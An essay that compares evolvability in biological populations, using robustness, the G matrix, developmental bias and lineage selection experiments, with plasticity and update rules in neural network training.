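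A sequence of 30 letters has 90 neighbours, because each letter can change to any of three others. If 72 of them fold into the same structure as the original, the sequence is robust, but a single mutation can lead to at most 18 new structures. A fragile sequence with only 18 such neighbours could reach up to 72. Wagner found that the more robust an individual sequence was, the fewer new structures lay one mutation away.

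For whole structures, he found the opposite. A structure is robust if the sequences that produce it are robust on average. Such structures tend to have very large genotype networks, and different parts of a network border on different new structures. A population that spreads through a large network can therefore reach more new structures than one confined to a small network, even though fewer of its mutations change the structure.

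Genotype networks can also describe Waddington's experiment. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* describes one layer of networks for each environment. Selection keeps the flies within the network of genotypes that produce the gap under heat shock. As the population spreads through that network, some flies reach genotypes that also produce the gap at normal temperatures.

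### When robustness slows adaptation

A population benefits from a large network only after spreading through it. In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) used a mathematical model to work out when robustness helps adaptation and when it hinders it. This depends on the population's size, its mutation rate, and how many of the possible phenotypes one individual can reach by mutation.

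Suppose there are 100 possible phenotypes, and a single mutation can take each genotype to only 10 of them. If a new environment favours one phenotype at random, a population of identical individuals has a 10% chance of being one mutation away from it. If mutations without visible effect have spread the population over 20 genotypes, each with its own random set of 10, the chance that at least one genotype can reach the favoured phenotype in one mutation is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

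But if every genotype can reach all 100 phenotypes, spreading out brings no new phenotypes within reach. Robustness then only slows adaptation, by reducing the share of mutations that change the phenotype. When each genotype can reach only some phenotypes, extreme robustness also slows adaptation, because almost no mutation leads out of the network. Adaptation in that case is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

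A small population, or one with a low mutation rate, may also remain clustered around a few genotypes when the environment changes, so that it has the drawback of robustness without the benefit of diversity. In asexual populations, hidden diversity may do little to speed up the evolution of traits that depend on many genes. Selection also cannot act on variation while it stays hidden, so even a population with plenty of it may respond slowly at first.

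Wagner's explanation relies on a population whose members explore different parts of a network at once. But a developer usually continues training from a single set of weights, so it is an open question whether neural networks have a counterpart.

Even among organisms, the stability of the present phenotype and the capacity for future change are different. For example, suppose two populations of RNA molecules have the same structure, and each sequence has 90 single-mutation neighbours, 72 of which preserve that structure. If the first population consists of identical copies of one sequence, single mutations can produce at most 18 new structures. If the second is spread over 20 sequences, single mutations might produce up to 360. A random mutation leaves the structure unchanged 80% of the time in both populations, so a biologist who measured only this stability could not tell which had more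 room to evolve.

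## Evolvability and constrained variation

The two RNA populations above are equally stable, but they differ in evolvability, the capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, trace the word to 1931, when it meant the ability to evolve. Biologists now use it in several narrower senses, concerning either the variation a population already has or its ability to generate more.

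### Existing variation and new variation

David Houle used "evolvability" in 1992 for the standing genetic variation in a population, meaning the heritable differences that already exist among its members. This variation determines how far selection can shift the population in the next generation. A breeder who keeps only the tallest plants will get taller plants if some of the differences in height are genetic, but not if they all come from differences in soil.

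In *Complex adaptations and the evolution of evolvability* (1996), Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg used "evolvability" to mean the ability to generate variation. In *Evolvability* (1998), Kirschner and Gerhart used it to mean the capacity to turn genetic differences into differences in phenotype. Evolvability in this sense depends on how organisms develop as well as on the genetic variants they carry now. It matters most over long periods, because selection tends to use up existing variation, and further adaptation then requires new mutations.

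A population can start with almost no genetic variation and still evolve substantially. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Selection had almost no genetic differences to act on at first, but new mutations have since made all the populations much better at growing in their flasks.

However, more variation does not guarantee more useful variation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which biologists gave some *E. coli* populations two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and others one, then selected for a new colour. The populations with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve the new colour faster. Often one copy stopped working before taking on a new function. In another experiment, populations first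 accumulated mutations that left a protein's yellow fluorescence intact. When the experimenters then selected for green, these populations adapted faster and reached higher fitness than populations without those mutations.

### Lande's equation

For standing variation, evolvability has an exact measure. It comes from an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979, which predicts how the averages of several traits change in one generation:

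response = Gβ

G, known as the G matrix, contains the heritable variances and covariances of the traits. A variance measures how much individuals differ in one trait for genetic reasons. A covariance is positive if genes that increase one trait tend to increase the other. β is the selection gradient, which measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same.

Suppose limb length and limb width each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so animals with genes for longer limbs mostly have wider limbs as well. Multiplying G by β gives

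change in length = 1 × β(length) + 0.9 × β(width)

change in width = 0.9 × β(length) + 1 × β(width)

If selection favours longer and wider limbs, with β = (1, 1), both traits increase by 1.9. If equally strong selection favours longer and thinner limbs, with β = (1, −1), length increases by only 0.1 and width decreases by only 0.1, because selection on each trait nearly cancels the effect of selection on the other.

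Evolvability in a direction is how far the population moves in the direction that selection favours, per unit of selection:

evolvability = βᵀGβ / |β|²

The numerator is the sum of each trait's response multiplied by its selection gradient, and the denominator is the sum of the squared gradients. This gives (1.9 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.9 for (1, 1) and (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1 for (1, −1). The population is therefore 19 times as evolvable in the first direction as in the second.

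| What selection favours | β | Change in length | Change in width | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and wider limbs | (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Longer limbs of any width | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Longer limbs, with a penalty for width | (1, −0.9) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Longer and thinner limbs | (1, −1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A trait's own variance is therefore a poor guide to how freely it can evolve. The variance of length is 1 in every row, but length increases by only 0.19 when selection on width is just strong enough to keep width constant.

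### The path to an optimum

Low evolvability in a direction can delay adaptation without preventing it. Suppose the best limbs in a new environment are 10 units longer than the present average and no wider. Let β be a tenth of the remaining distance to this optimum in each generation, and let G stay constant. Applying Lande's equation again and again gives

| Generation | Increase in length | Increase in width |
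|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The limbs become much wider at first, although extra width only lowers fitness. The distance to the optimum has equal parts along (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the population covers 19% of the remaining distance per generation along (1, 1) and only 1% along (1, −1). Error patterns in a neural network shrink at unequal rates in the same way when the eigenvalues of its neural tangent kernel differ.

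If the covariance were exactly 1, the population would have no genetic variation along (1, −1). It would stop with limbs 5 units longer and 5 units wider, and only new mutations could take it further.

### Lines of least resistance

In the limb example, the population has the most genetic variance in the direction (1, 1). The evolutionary biologist Dolph Schluter called the direction of most variance the genetic line of least resistance, and found that stickleback fish had evolved closer to it than chance would predict. He expected this effect only early in divergence, before selection overcame it, as in the calculation above. But *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (Stansfield and Parsons, 2024) reports that stickleback evolution had followed the line for at least 4 million years, as far back as Schluter's data went.

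They describe similar results for rodents, which followed the line for 6.5 million years before departing from it. In *Anolis* lizards, dung beetles and fruit flies, the match seems to have lasted for tens of millions of years. They also cite a finding that evolution was three to four times slower when selection did not favour the direction with the most variance. The pattern is common but has counter-examples.

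Standing variation alone can't easily explain these matches, because the G matrix changes. Lande's equation strictly predicts only one generation ahead, and some studies found that G shifted within a few generations. Still, a review of published comparisons found that G matrices were broadly similar in 74% of studies that compared populations, species, sexes or experimental treatments. The direction of greatest variance was especially stable.

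The match could also arise because selection shaped the variation. If selection favours the same combinations of traits for a long time, development may evolve to produce those combinations more readily. The G matrix would then align with the direction of past evolution without having caused it. Stansfield and Parsons argue that variation and evolution influence each other, and cite wildflowers whose G matrices diverged as they adapted to different habitats. Comparisons of living species can show the match but cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

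### Developmental constraint and bias

The G matrix describes the variation in a population but does not explain why some combinations of traits are common and others rare. *Developmental constraints and evolution*, a 1985 review by John Maynard Smith and co-authors, offered part of an explanation. It defined a developmental constraint as a bias towards producing some phenotypes rather than others, caused by the structure and workings of the developmental system. This definition later became standard, but the review advised extreme caution in attributing evolutionary trends to such constraints.

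Some biologists now distinguish between bias and constraint. Development biases variation if it makes some phenotypes less likely than others, and constrains it if it makes some impossible. In the limb example, a covariance of 0.9 would count as a bias and a covariance of 1 as a constraint. Since about 2000, biologists have also paid more attention to the benefits of bias, which speeds up adaptation when selection favours the common variants.

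In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad (2021) objects to the terms "developmental constraint" and "developmental bias". A statistical bias is a departure from an expected value, so a developmental bias must be a departure from some expected distribution of phenotypes. The implied expectation is that bodies can vary equally in every direction. Biologists rarely stated this assumption, but they needed it to argue that natural selection alone determines the direction of evolution.

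Salazar-Ciudad argues that no developmental system could work like this. One of his examples is a computer model of a flat sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal, and the cells that receive it contract, which makes the sheet bend. Mutations that change the strength of these interactions can alter only how much the sheet curves overall and how quickly the curvature fades with distance from the edge. To curve more strongly at a distance from the edge, the sheet would need a differently wired gene network, which would take many mutations.

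Without development, there would be no limbs or bent sheets to vary. He therefore regards development as the source of variation and thinks it makes no sense to blame it for the absence of phenotypes that nobody had reason to expect. He wants biologists to ask which phenotypes a given kind of development can produce.

This is a good objection to the word "bias", but it does not affect Lande's equation, which needs no neutral standard because the G matrix only measures how much variation there is in each direction. A claim that development changed the course of evolution still needs a comparison, but it can compare two possible systems without treating either as unbiased. For example, if limb length and width had no covariance, selection along (1, −1) would produce a response of (1, −1), ten times the response with a covariance of 0.9.

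### How the supply of mutations affects the outcome

Experimenters can make this kind of comparison directly by changing how organisms mutate. Li and colleagues describe work by Deepa Agashe's group, which altered the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli* so that different types of mutation became common. Strains that mostly produced mutation types that were rare in the original bacterium had access to more beneficial mutations. Strains that exaggerated the original bacterium's mutation bias had up to ten times fewer. A likely reason is that the bacterium's ancestors had already undergone most of the common mutations.

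In *Bias in the introduction of variation as an orienting factor in evolution* (2001), Yampolsky and Stoltzfus explained how such differences can affect which adaptation evolves. Selection can favour a variant only after a mutation has introduced it. Suppose two mutations would each improve an organism, but it can use only one. Mutation A raises fitness by 1% and B by 2%, but A occurs four times as often.

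Most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare, even beneficial ones. In a large population, a mutation with a small advantage s escapes this fate with a probability of about 2s, which is 2% for A and 4% for B. The relative rates at which successful mutations arise are therefore

A : B = 4 × 2% : 1 × 4% = 2 : 1

If successful mutations are so rare that the first one spreads before another appears, A spreads two times out of three, even though B is better. If the population is so large that both arise in every generation, they compete directly and B almost always prevails. The theory therefore applies when beneficial mutations are scarce. Even then, selection is necessary for either mutation to spread.

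Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* agree with this prediction. In his doctoral thesis, Michael Barnett reports that the bacteria sometimes evolved along the most likely mutational path to a phenotype that was not the best available, which he calls "survival of the likeliest".

### Selection has no foresight

Developmental systems and mutation rates are themselves products of evolution, so evolvability can change, but it is much less clear whether selection can improve it. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) set out the usual objection in *Evolutionary Connectionism*. Selection favours variants that are useful now and cannot favour one because it will help descendants in a new environment. Without selection for long-term success, evolutionary changes to development could just as well make later adaptation harder as easier.

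One reply is that selection can also act among lineages. Suppose an environment keeps changing, and a lineage dies out if it fails to produce a suitable mutant after any change. A lineage that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of surviving 20 changes, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance. After enough changes, most surviving lineages will be good at producing suitable mutants, even though selection acted only on whether they had survived past changes.

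This mechanism is weaker than ordinary selection because lineages die out and replace one another much more slowly than individuals do. A mutation that improves evolvability must survive long enough to produce a benefit and stay linked to that benefit. The LTEE, the website of the long-term *E. coli* experiment, explains how this can happen with hypermutators, cells whose faulty DNA repair gives them a high mutation rate. They are about 1% less fit because they produce more harmful mutations, and they normally make up 0.01% to 0.1% of a population. But if a hypermutator produces the next very beneficial mutation, its high mutation rate spreads with that mutation. Sexual reproduction would soon separate the two by mixing genes.

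A hypermutator's mutation rate is roughly 100 times the normal one. If this applies equally to beneficial mutations, hypermutators that make up 0.1% of a population produce about 9% of its beneficial mutations, and those that make up 0.01% produce about 1%. Over many rounds, a hypermutator is likely to win. Six of the 12 *E. coli* populations became hypermutable within 50,000 generations. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports that the strains that succeeded in the long run in the same experiment were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

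A mutation can also spread because it is useful now and improve evolvability as a side effect. Andreas Wagner (2023), in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, looked for such mutations in a bacterial protein, using measurements of how well *E. coli* grew with 7,882 of the 8,000 possible variants at three positions. A beneficial mutation counted as evolvability-enhancing if it also improved the average effect of the next mutation, beyond its own contribution to fitness.

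Only 0.39% of all the mutations qualified, but after one of them, an average of 36% of the possible next mutations were beneficial, compared with 21% before it. In simulations of adaptation, populations that acquired such a mutation had higher fitness after three steps than those that did not. The advantage could not last long, because most populations were close to maximum fitness by the fourth step. Wagner's result shows that immediate fitness and evolvability can improve together, at least in a small part of one protein.

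### Three years of selection among lineages

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested lineage selection directly in the bacterium *P. fluorescens*. Each lineage had to switch repeatedly between making cellulose and not making it, each time by a new mutation. According to ESPCI Paris' *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*, the experiment began with a single genotype that made cellulose. The experimenters selected a mutant that had lost this ability, then one that had regained it. A lineage that failed to produce the required mutant in time went extinct, and a successful lineage replaced it.

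In the three-year experiment, the team identified more than 500 mutations and worked out their order. Early mutations affected many different genes. One lineage eventually evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene. Cells often miscopy such repeats by adding or dropping a unit, which can disable a gene, and a later error can restore it. The repeat therefore let random mutations switch the gene off and on again. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, the mutation rate at this site was up to 10,000 times that of the original lineage.

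In this experiment, selection within a lineage favoured cells with the phenotype that was useful at the time, while selection among lineages favoured those that could reliably produce the next mutant. When a lineage went extinct, a copy of a successful one replaced it and could then improve the switch further. Barnett and colleagues also found that lineages with the mutable site more often acquired additional adaptive mutations.

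The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build a feature that makes future adaptation easier. But the conditions were very favourable. The environment alternated between the same two demands, failure meant extinction, and the experimenters replaced every lineage that failed. The institute writes that such bacteria can "anticipate" changes, but they can do so only because the same changes happened many times before. The switch doesn't prepare them for a demand their ancestors never faced.

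### Mobile elements in *E. coli*

A source of new variation can also help at first and do harm later. Bacteria carry insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, where they can disable a gene or change its activity. In *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* (2021), Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues tracked insertion sequences through 50,000 generations of the *E. coli* experiment. In populations with a normal mutation rate, they caused about 35% of the mutations that became common.

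The population Ara+1 had by far the most activity. Its ancestor carried five copies of an element called IS150, and its descendants carried 40 after 50,000 generations. By generation 2,000, a cell from this population was about 24% fitter than the ancestor. One insertion accounted for about 8 percentage points of that gain, another for 5 to 6, and a deletion caused by IS150 for 1 to 2. These estimates come from tests of the individual changes, so they are good evidence that IS150 helped the population adapt.

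After 50,000 generations, however, Ara+1 had gained less fitness than any other population. Across the nine populations with reliable fitness measurements, those with more mutations from mobile elements tended to be less fit (correlation −0.91). On the fitted line, 30 more of these mutations corresponded to a relative fitness about 0.24 lower, where the ancestor's fitness is 1.

Consuegra and colleagues also found that the effect changed over time. In the first 4,000 generations, each mutation caused by a mobile element was associated with a fitness increase of 0.014. From generation 5,000 onwards, each was associated with a decrease of 0.0043. The early increase is weak evidence of a benefit by itself, because fitness and the number of mutations both rise over time and this analysis did not correct for that. In analyses that did, additional copies seemed to reduce fitness throughout, although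 the early estimates were uncertain. The evidence for an early benefit therefore comes mainly from the insertions in Ara+1.

The evidence for the later harm is also correlational, because nobody assigned different numbers of mobile elements to the populations. Consuegra and colleagues suggest that early insertions may have closed off some routes to further adaptation. This is plausible, since an insertion that disables a gene may help a cell now but remove something that could have been useful later. The copies may also have caused more harmful mutations. IS150 had become less active in some cells from generation 40,000, which could be the result of selection against such damage or a side effect of other changes.

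### Generalising from past environments

Evolution can prepare a lineage for an environment it has never encountered if that environment resembles earlier ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compare this with machine learning. A model can answer new questions correctly if it has learned a pattern in its training examples that also holds for those questions. This doesn't require foresight, and Kouvaris and colleagues argue that the same is true of evolution.

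They tested the idea in a computer model of organisms with four body parts, such as wings and antennae, and four traits per part. Each part has two useful forms, for example wings present or wings absent. The genotype consists of the starting activity of each gene and a network of interactions among the genes. During development, the network turns the starting activities into an adult phenotype. Its fitness is

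fitness = ½ (1 + m) − λc

where m is the average match between the traits and the current target, from −1 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. The cost of the network's connections is c, and λ sets how much this cost matters. With no cost, an organism that has 12 of 16 traits right and 4 exactly wrong has m = 0.5 and a fitness of 0.75.

The model evolves a single lineage, introducing one mutation at a time and keeping it only if it raises fitness in the current environment. Mutations to the network are much smaller and rarer than mutations to the starting activities, so the network changes slowly and can retain traces of several environments.

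Kouvaris and colleagues defined a family of eight targets by combining the same body parts in different ways, and let the model evolve towards three of them in turn. They then kept the evolved network fixed, gave it 5,000 random sets of starting activities and recorded which adult phenotypes it produced. This measures the variation that development can produce without further selection.

The results depended on how often the target changed during 24 million generations of evolution.

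| Generations between changes | Phenotypes that the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that was never a target |
| 40,000 | All three past targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | Only the first target |

When the target changed rapidly, the network settled on the most common form of each part across the targets. When it changed very slowly, the network became so specialised for the first target that it could no longer adapt its development to later ones. At the intermediate rate, the network retained all three past targets and also combined their parts in new ways. But it still produced past targets too often, and it did not produce the whole family at any rate of change.

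### Over-fitting as narrowed variation

Over-fitting explains this preference for past targets. The four traits within a body part always occur in the same two arrangements, so a network that links them does well in every environment. Different parts can also match by coincidence when there are only three targets. If two targets have both antennae and a tail and the third has neither, a network that links the two parts will reproduce all three more reliably. It will then struggle to produce antennae without a tail, which a later environment may require.

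Kouvaris and colleagues followed this process over time, changing the target every 20,000 generations. At first, the network's phenotypes came to resemble both the three past targets and the family as a whole. Later, they kept getting closer to the past targets but matched the whole family less well. Selection continued to raise fitness in past environments by removing variation that would have been useful in others, so the network became canalised at the expense of its evolvability.

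The loss can be measured by the entropy, in bits, of the phenotypes that the network produces. A network that varies all four body parts independently between two forms produces 16 equally likely combinations, which gives an entropy of 4 bits. A network that produces only the three past targets, equally often, has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Both networks have lost the many useless mixtures within body parts that were originally possible, but the second has also lost useful combinations of parts.

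Methods that reduce over-fitting in machine learning also helped here. Random noise in the targets made coincidental links harder to learn, but it only delayed the narrowing. A penalty on the squared strength of each connection, which is closely related to weight decay, prevented the network's ability to generalise from declining. A penalty on the absolute strength of each connection favoured networks with few connections and worked best. It removed the weak links between body parts and left the strong ones within them, and the resulting network produced the whole family, including a phenotype that was missing under the other conditions.

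To test whether this variation helped adaptation, Kouvaris and colleagues kept the networks fixed and let only the starting activities evolve towards each of the eight targets, repeating this 1,000 times per target. Networks that had evolved with noise or penalties on connections reached the targets faster than the network that had evolved without either, and the one with few connections improved the most.

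Each mutation in the model spreads only through its immediate effect on fitness, which answers the objection about foresight without invoking selection among lineages. But the fitness penalty for connections has to apply in every generation and be the right size. When it was too low, the network over-fitted, and when it was too high, the network learned nothing useful from its past environments. The best-performing penalty also suited this particular problem, in which the body parts were independent. A lineage whose next environment required a new form of wing would gain little from a network that had learned to recombine the old forms.

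## Where gradient updating departs from heritable variation

The network in Kouvaris and colleagues' model learned its targets through random mutation and selection, but it over-fitted much as a network trained by gradient steps would. Penalties on its connections also helped in much the same way. The mathematics behind this similarity also helps to show where mutation and selection differ from gradient training.

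### One equation for selection and learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Suppose variant i makes up a share q_i of the population and has the trait value θ_i. A generation later, its share is q′_i and its value is θ′_i. The average has then changed by

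Δθ = Σ (q′_i − q_i) θ_i + Σ q′_i (θ′_i − θ_i)

The left-hand sum covers variants that become more or less common, and the right-hand sum covers variants that themselves change. Fitness w_i is the factor by which a variant's share grows, so q′_i = w_i q_i, and the average fitness is 1. This turns the left-hand sum into a covariance:

Σ q_i (w_i − 1) θ_i = Cov(w, θ) = Var(θ) · f

where f is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. For example, three equally common variants have the values 0, 1 and 2 and the fitnesses 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The variance is 2/3 and the slope is 0.2, so the average rises by 0.13.

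With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances, and f becomes a list of slopes. Frank writes b for the right-hand sum and adds random noise ξ with an average of zero:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

He calls this the force-metric-bias law. The force f points towards improvement, the metric M determines how far each trait moves in response, and the bias b covers changes that do not come from selection. Lande's equation contains only the Mf term.

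Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the variants become more alike until only one list of values remains. The slopes f then become the gradient, but the covariances shrink to zero and can no longer supply M. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, the same for every weight. In Newton's method, it is the inverse of the Hessian. Adam uses a different M for each weight, and its b carries over part of the earlier steps.

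The law holds for any learning process because it only divides change into parts. Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change". It is therefore not evidence that networks and populations learn in the same way. It does show that a population's M comes from variation among its members, while a network's M comes from a programmer's choice.

### Mutation and selection on a single network

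In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved the stronger result that a simple form of evolution follows the gradient without computing it. Their procedure adds a random change ε, of typical size σ, to every weight of one network. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−κΔL) if the loss rises by ΔL, where κ sets how strict selection is.

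Half of all very small mutations point downhill, and the procedure accepts every one of them. It accepts an uphill mutation with a probability of about 1 − κ ε·∇L. If it accepted all mutations, they would average to zero. Because it rejects a few of the uphill ones, the average change per step is

−(κσ²/2) ∇L

This is a gradient step with a learning rate of κσ²/2. If the procedure never accepts a worse network, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the loss is.

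The proof requires mutations so small that the loss changes almost linearly across them, although Whitelam and colleagues also saw the match in simulations with larger ones. The proof also concerns the average over many runs from the same starting point. In a single run, every weight also moves at random. Suppose σ is 0.01, κ is 100 and the network has one weight, with a slope of 0.1. The average change is 0.0005 per step, while a typical random change is 0.01. The typical random movement stays larger than the steady movement until step 400, when both total 0.2.

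The procedure needs only one network. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, in which populations of networks interact or the network's structure mutates, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### Selection among behaviours

Reinforcement learning resembles selection among existing variants if each behaviour counts as a variant and its probability as its share. The policy gradient, the basic update in this kind of training, changes the logit of behaviour i in proportion to

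π_i (r_i − r̄)

If fitness is proportional to reward, selection changes a variant's share by

q_i (r_i − r̄) / r̄

The expressions for selection and the policy gradient are nearly the same, but selection changes a behaviour's share directly, while the policy gradient changes its logit. When a behaviour is rare, the effect of its logit on its probability is again proportional to that probability, so rare behaviours spread much more slowly under the policy gradient.

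In the earlier example, behaviour C has a probability of 0.0001 and earns twice the reward of the others. Under selection, its share would double in each early generation and pass one half after 14 generations. Under the policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, the first doubling would take about 6,400 average steps. A population of a million would also start with about 100 copies of C, whereas a model has to sample C before it can learn from it.

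This difference depends on the choice of M. The natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities, removes the extra factor of π_i for a simple softmax model. As under selection, each behaviour's growth rate then depends on its reward and not on how common it is.

### The kernel and the G matrix

For small changes, a network's outputs respond almost linearly to its weights. Let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight, so that a weight change Δθ alters the outputs by about JΔθ. Let e be the list of how strongly the loss rises with each output. The gradient for the weights is Jᵀe, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped, so a gradient step changes the outputs by about

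−γ J Jᵀ e

J Jᵀ is the neural tangent kernel.

In a population, J can describe development, as the table of how strongly each trait responds to each gene. If V contains the variances and covariances of the genes, the heritable variation in the traits is approximately

G ≈ J V Jᵀ

By Lande's equation, the traits then respond to a selection gradient β by J V Jᵀ β. Replacing β with −e gives the gradient step, except with V in place of γ. The kernel therefore corresponds to the G matrix, and plain gradient descent corresponds to a population in which every gene varies equally and independently.

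Suppose one gene makes limbs longer and wider, and another makes them longer and thinner:

length = gene 1 + gene 2

width = gene 1 − gene 2

If gene 1 has a variance of 0.95 and gene 2 a variance of 0.05, length and width each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, as in the earlier limb example. The table compares this population with one in which gene 2 does not vary, and with a gradient step at a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient step spreads the first population's total variance evenly over the two genes. Each cell gives the change in length, then the change in width.

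| What improves fitness | Variances 0.95 and 0.05 | Variances 1 and 0 | Gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and wider limbs | 1.9, 1.9 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Longer and thinner limbs | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Development follows the same rules in all three cases, so the differences come from V alone.

A population gets its heritable variance, V, from mutation and recombination, and selection uses it up. For a gene with two variants, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of one variant. As p rises from 50% to 99%, this falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, and the response to the same selection falls with it. When one variant disappears, the response stops. Gradient descent doesn't need a population of existing variants, because the program recomputes the slope for every weight at each step.

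A network can instead become less responsive through changes in J. For a behaviour with probability π, J contains the factor π(1 − π), which slows any change to a nearly certain behaviour and has the same form as p(1 − p) in a population. Silent units have a stronger effect because they make some entries of J zero. If the optimiser stays the same, training can therefore make a network less plastic only by changing J, whereas a population can become less evolvable through changes in either J or V.

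### Two ways of being stuck

In the population without variation in gene 2, longer and thinner limbs would raise fitness, and development could produce them if gene 2 changed. But selection has no variants to act on, so the population stays where it is until a mutation occurs. Gradient descent would change gene 2 immediately, because it needs only the slope of fitness with respect to gene 2.

The opposite failure occurs in a ReLU unit with an input between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −2. The weighted input plus the bias is at most −1, so the unit's output and gradient are zero for every input. Ordinary training noise does not help, because it comes from differences between batches and this unit's gradient is zero in every batch.

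A random change to the bias can reactivate the unit if it exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time when the changes have a standard deviation of 1. Among 20 copies with independent changes, at least one would have an active unit 97% of the time.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, a single change would almost never be large enough to reactivate a silent unit. But the unit's bias has no effect on the loss while the unit is silent, so every small change to the bias survives selection and the changes add up. Over 100 steps, the bias would rise far enough to reactivate the unit in about 29% of runs. The reactivation in these runs comes from the random part of Whitelam and colleagues' result, which disappears when averaged over runs. Populations drift through genotype networks in the same way.

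Reactivating a unit does not by itself improve the network, and selection will tend to reject the mutation that reactivated it if the unit's output raises the loss. If the unit stays active, it has a gradient again and ordinary training can use it. The random changes also affect the rest of the network, where they may damage weights that old abilities depend on.

### Populations, recombination and finite trials

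Developers usually continue training from one set of weights, so a gradient run is a single lineage. Whitelam and colleagues' proof shows that following a slope doesn't require a population. But a population can contain members that succeed at different things. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compare one answer from each of N models with N answers from a single model that has the same average success rate:

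1 − Π (1 − p_i) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N

Here p_i is the success rate of model i and p̄ is the average. If one model solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, one attempt from each gives a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model that solves it 50% of the time. A single network has to keep such alternatives within one output distribution, which reinforcement learning tends to narrow. Frank notes that Adam uses a history of past weights as a partial substitute for a population, but that history comes from a single lineage.

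The lack of recombination probably matters less. In an asexual population, useful mutations in different individuals compete, and a mutation in a losing lineage may have to arise again in the winning one. Recombination can bring such mutations together in one individual. A gradient step also combines useful changes, because it adds up the changes computed from each example in a batch and applies them to all the weights at once.

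Separately trained models can sometimes be combined as well. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained copies of one language model with two methods, then averaged their weights in several proportions. The mixtures often matched or outperformed both parents. Both parents came from the same pre-trained model, so this may not work for models that started from different random weights.

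A gradient also describes only the slope at the current weights, whereas a mutation tests a change of finite size. Suppose a model earns a reward only if a particular weight exceeds 1. When that weight is 0, the slope is flat, but random changes with a standard deviation of 1 earn the reward 16% of the time and show which way to move the weight. However, each trial gives only one score for the whole network, while backpropagation gives a slope for every weight. GRPO and similar methods also use finite trials, but they vary the answers instead of the weights.

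*Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (Ng and Kinjo, 2022) compares network training to Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms change in response to a need and pass the change on. The training program calculates which weight changes would reduce the error and makes them. Darwinian mutations, by contrast, occur whether or not they would help, and selection acts on them afterwards.

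### Selection between training runs

Lineages do not compete within a gradient-based training run, so a step that lowers the loss now but makes later learning harder carries no penalty. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a bacterial lineage that could not adapt again went extinct.

Developers apply a form of selection when they train several versions of a model and keep one. This favours plasticity only if their criterion for choosing depends on it. In Han and colleagues' study of weight decay, for example, the model with the lowest pre-training loss was often not the best one after fine-tuning. Inheritance is also often incomplete. If the next model starts from random weights, it inherits only the training recipe, so any plasticity that came from the previous model's weights is lost.

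### Hidden and renewed variation in networks

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes gradient training as selection from variation that exists only at the start. A large network begins with many random weight patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. Erden and Faltings argue that the network cannot then build new variation on what it has already learned without damaging that learning, because a gradient from new data affects the whole network. The immune system, by contrast, multiplies the cells that recognise a germ and introduces new mutations into them.

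J changes as a network learns, so training can create patterns that the random start did not contain. If J never changed, the fixed pool would be an accurate picture, because every change in the outputs would combine patterns already present in the initial kernel. In one example of new patterns, Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to combine rules from pre-training into shortcuts that never appeared in its training text. The variation in that case came from sampling different answers, and reinforcement learning then selected among them.

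New learning can leave most of a network's weights almost unchanged. After Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row with GRPO, about 88% of its weights had moved by no more than 0.00001, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU had risen from 77.5% to 78.3%. Erden and Faltings' argument is stronger for networks that have already lost plasticity, because gradient steps alone may not revive dead units or separate duplicate ones.

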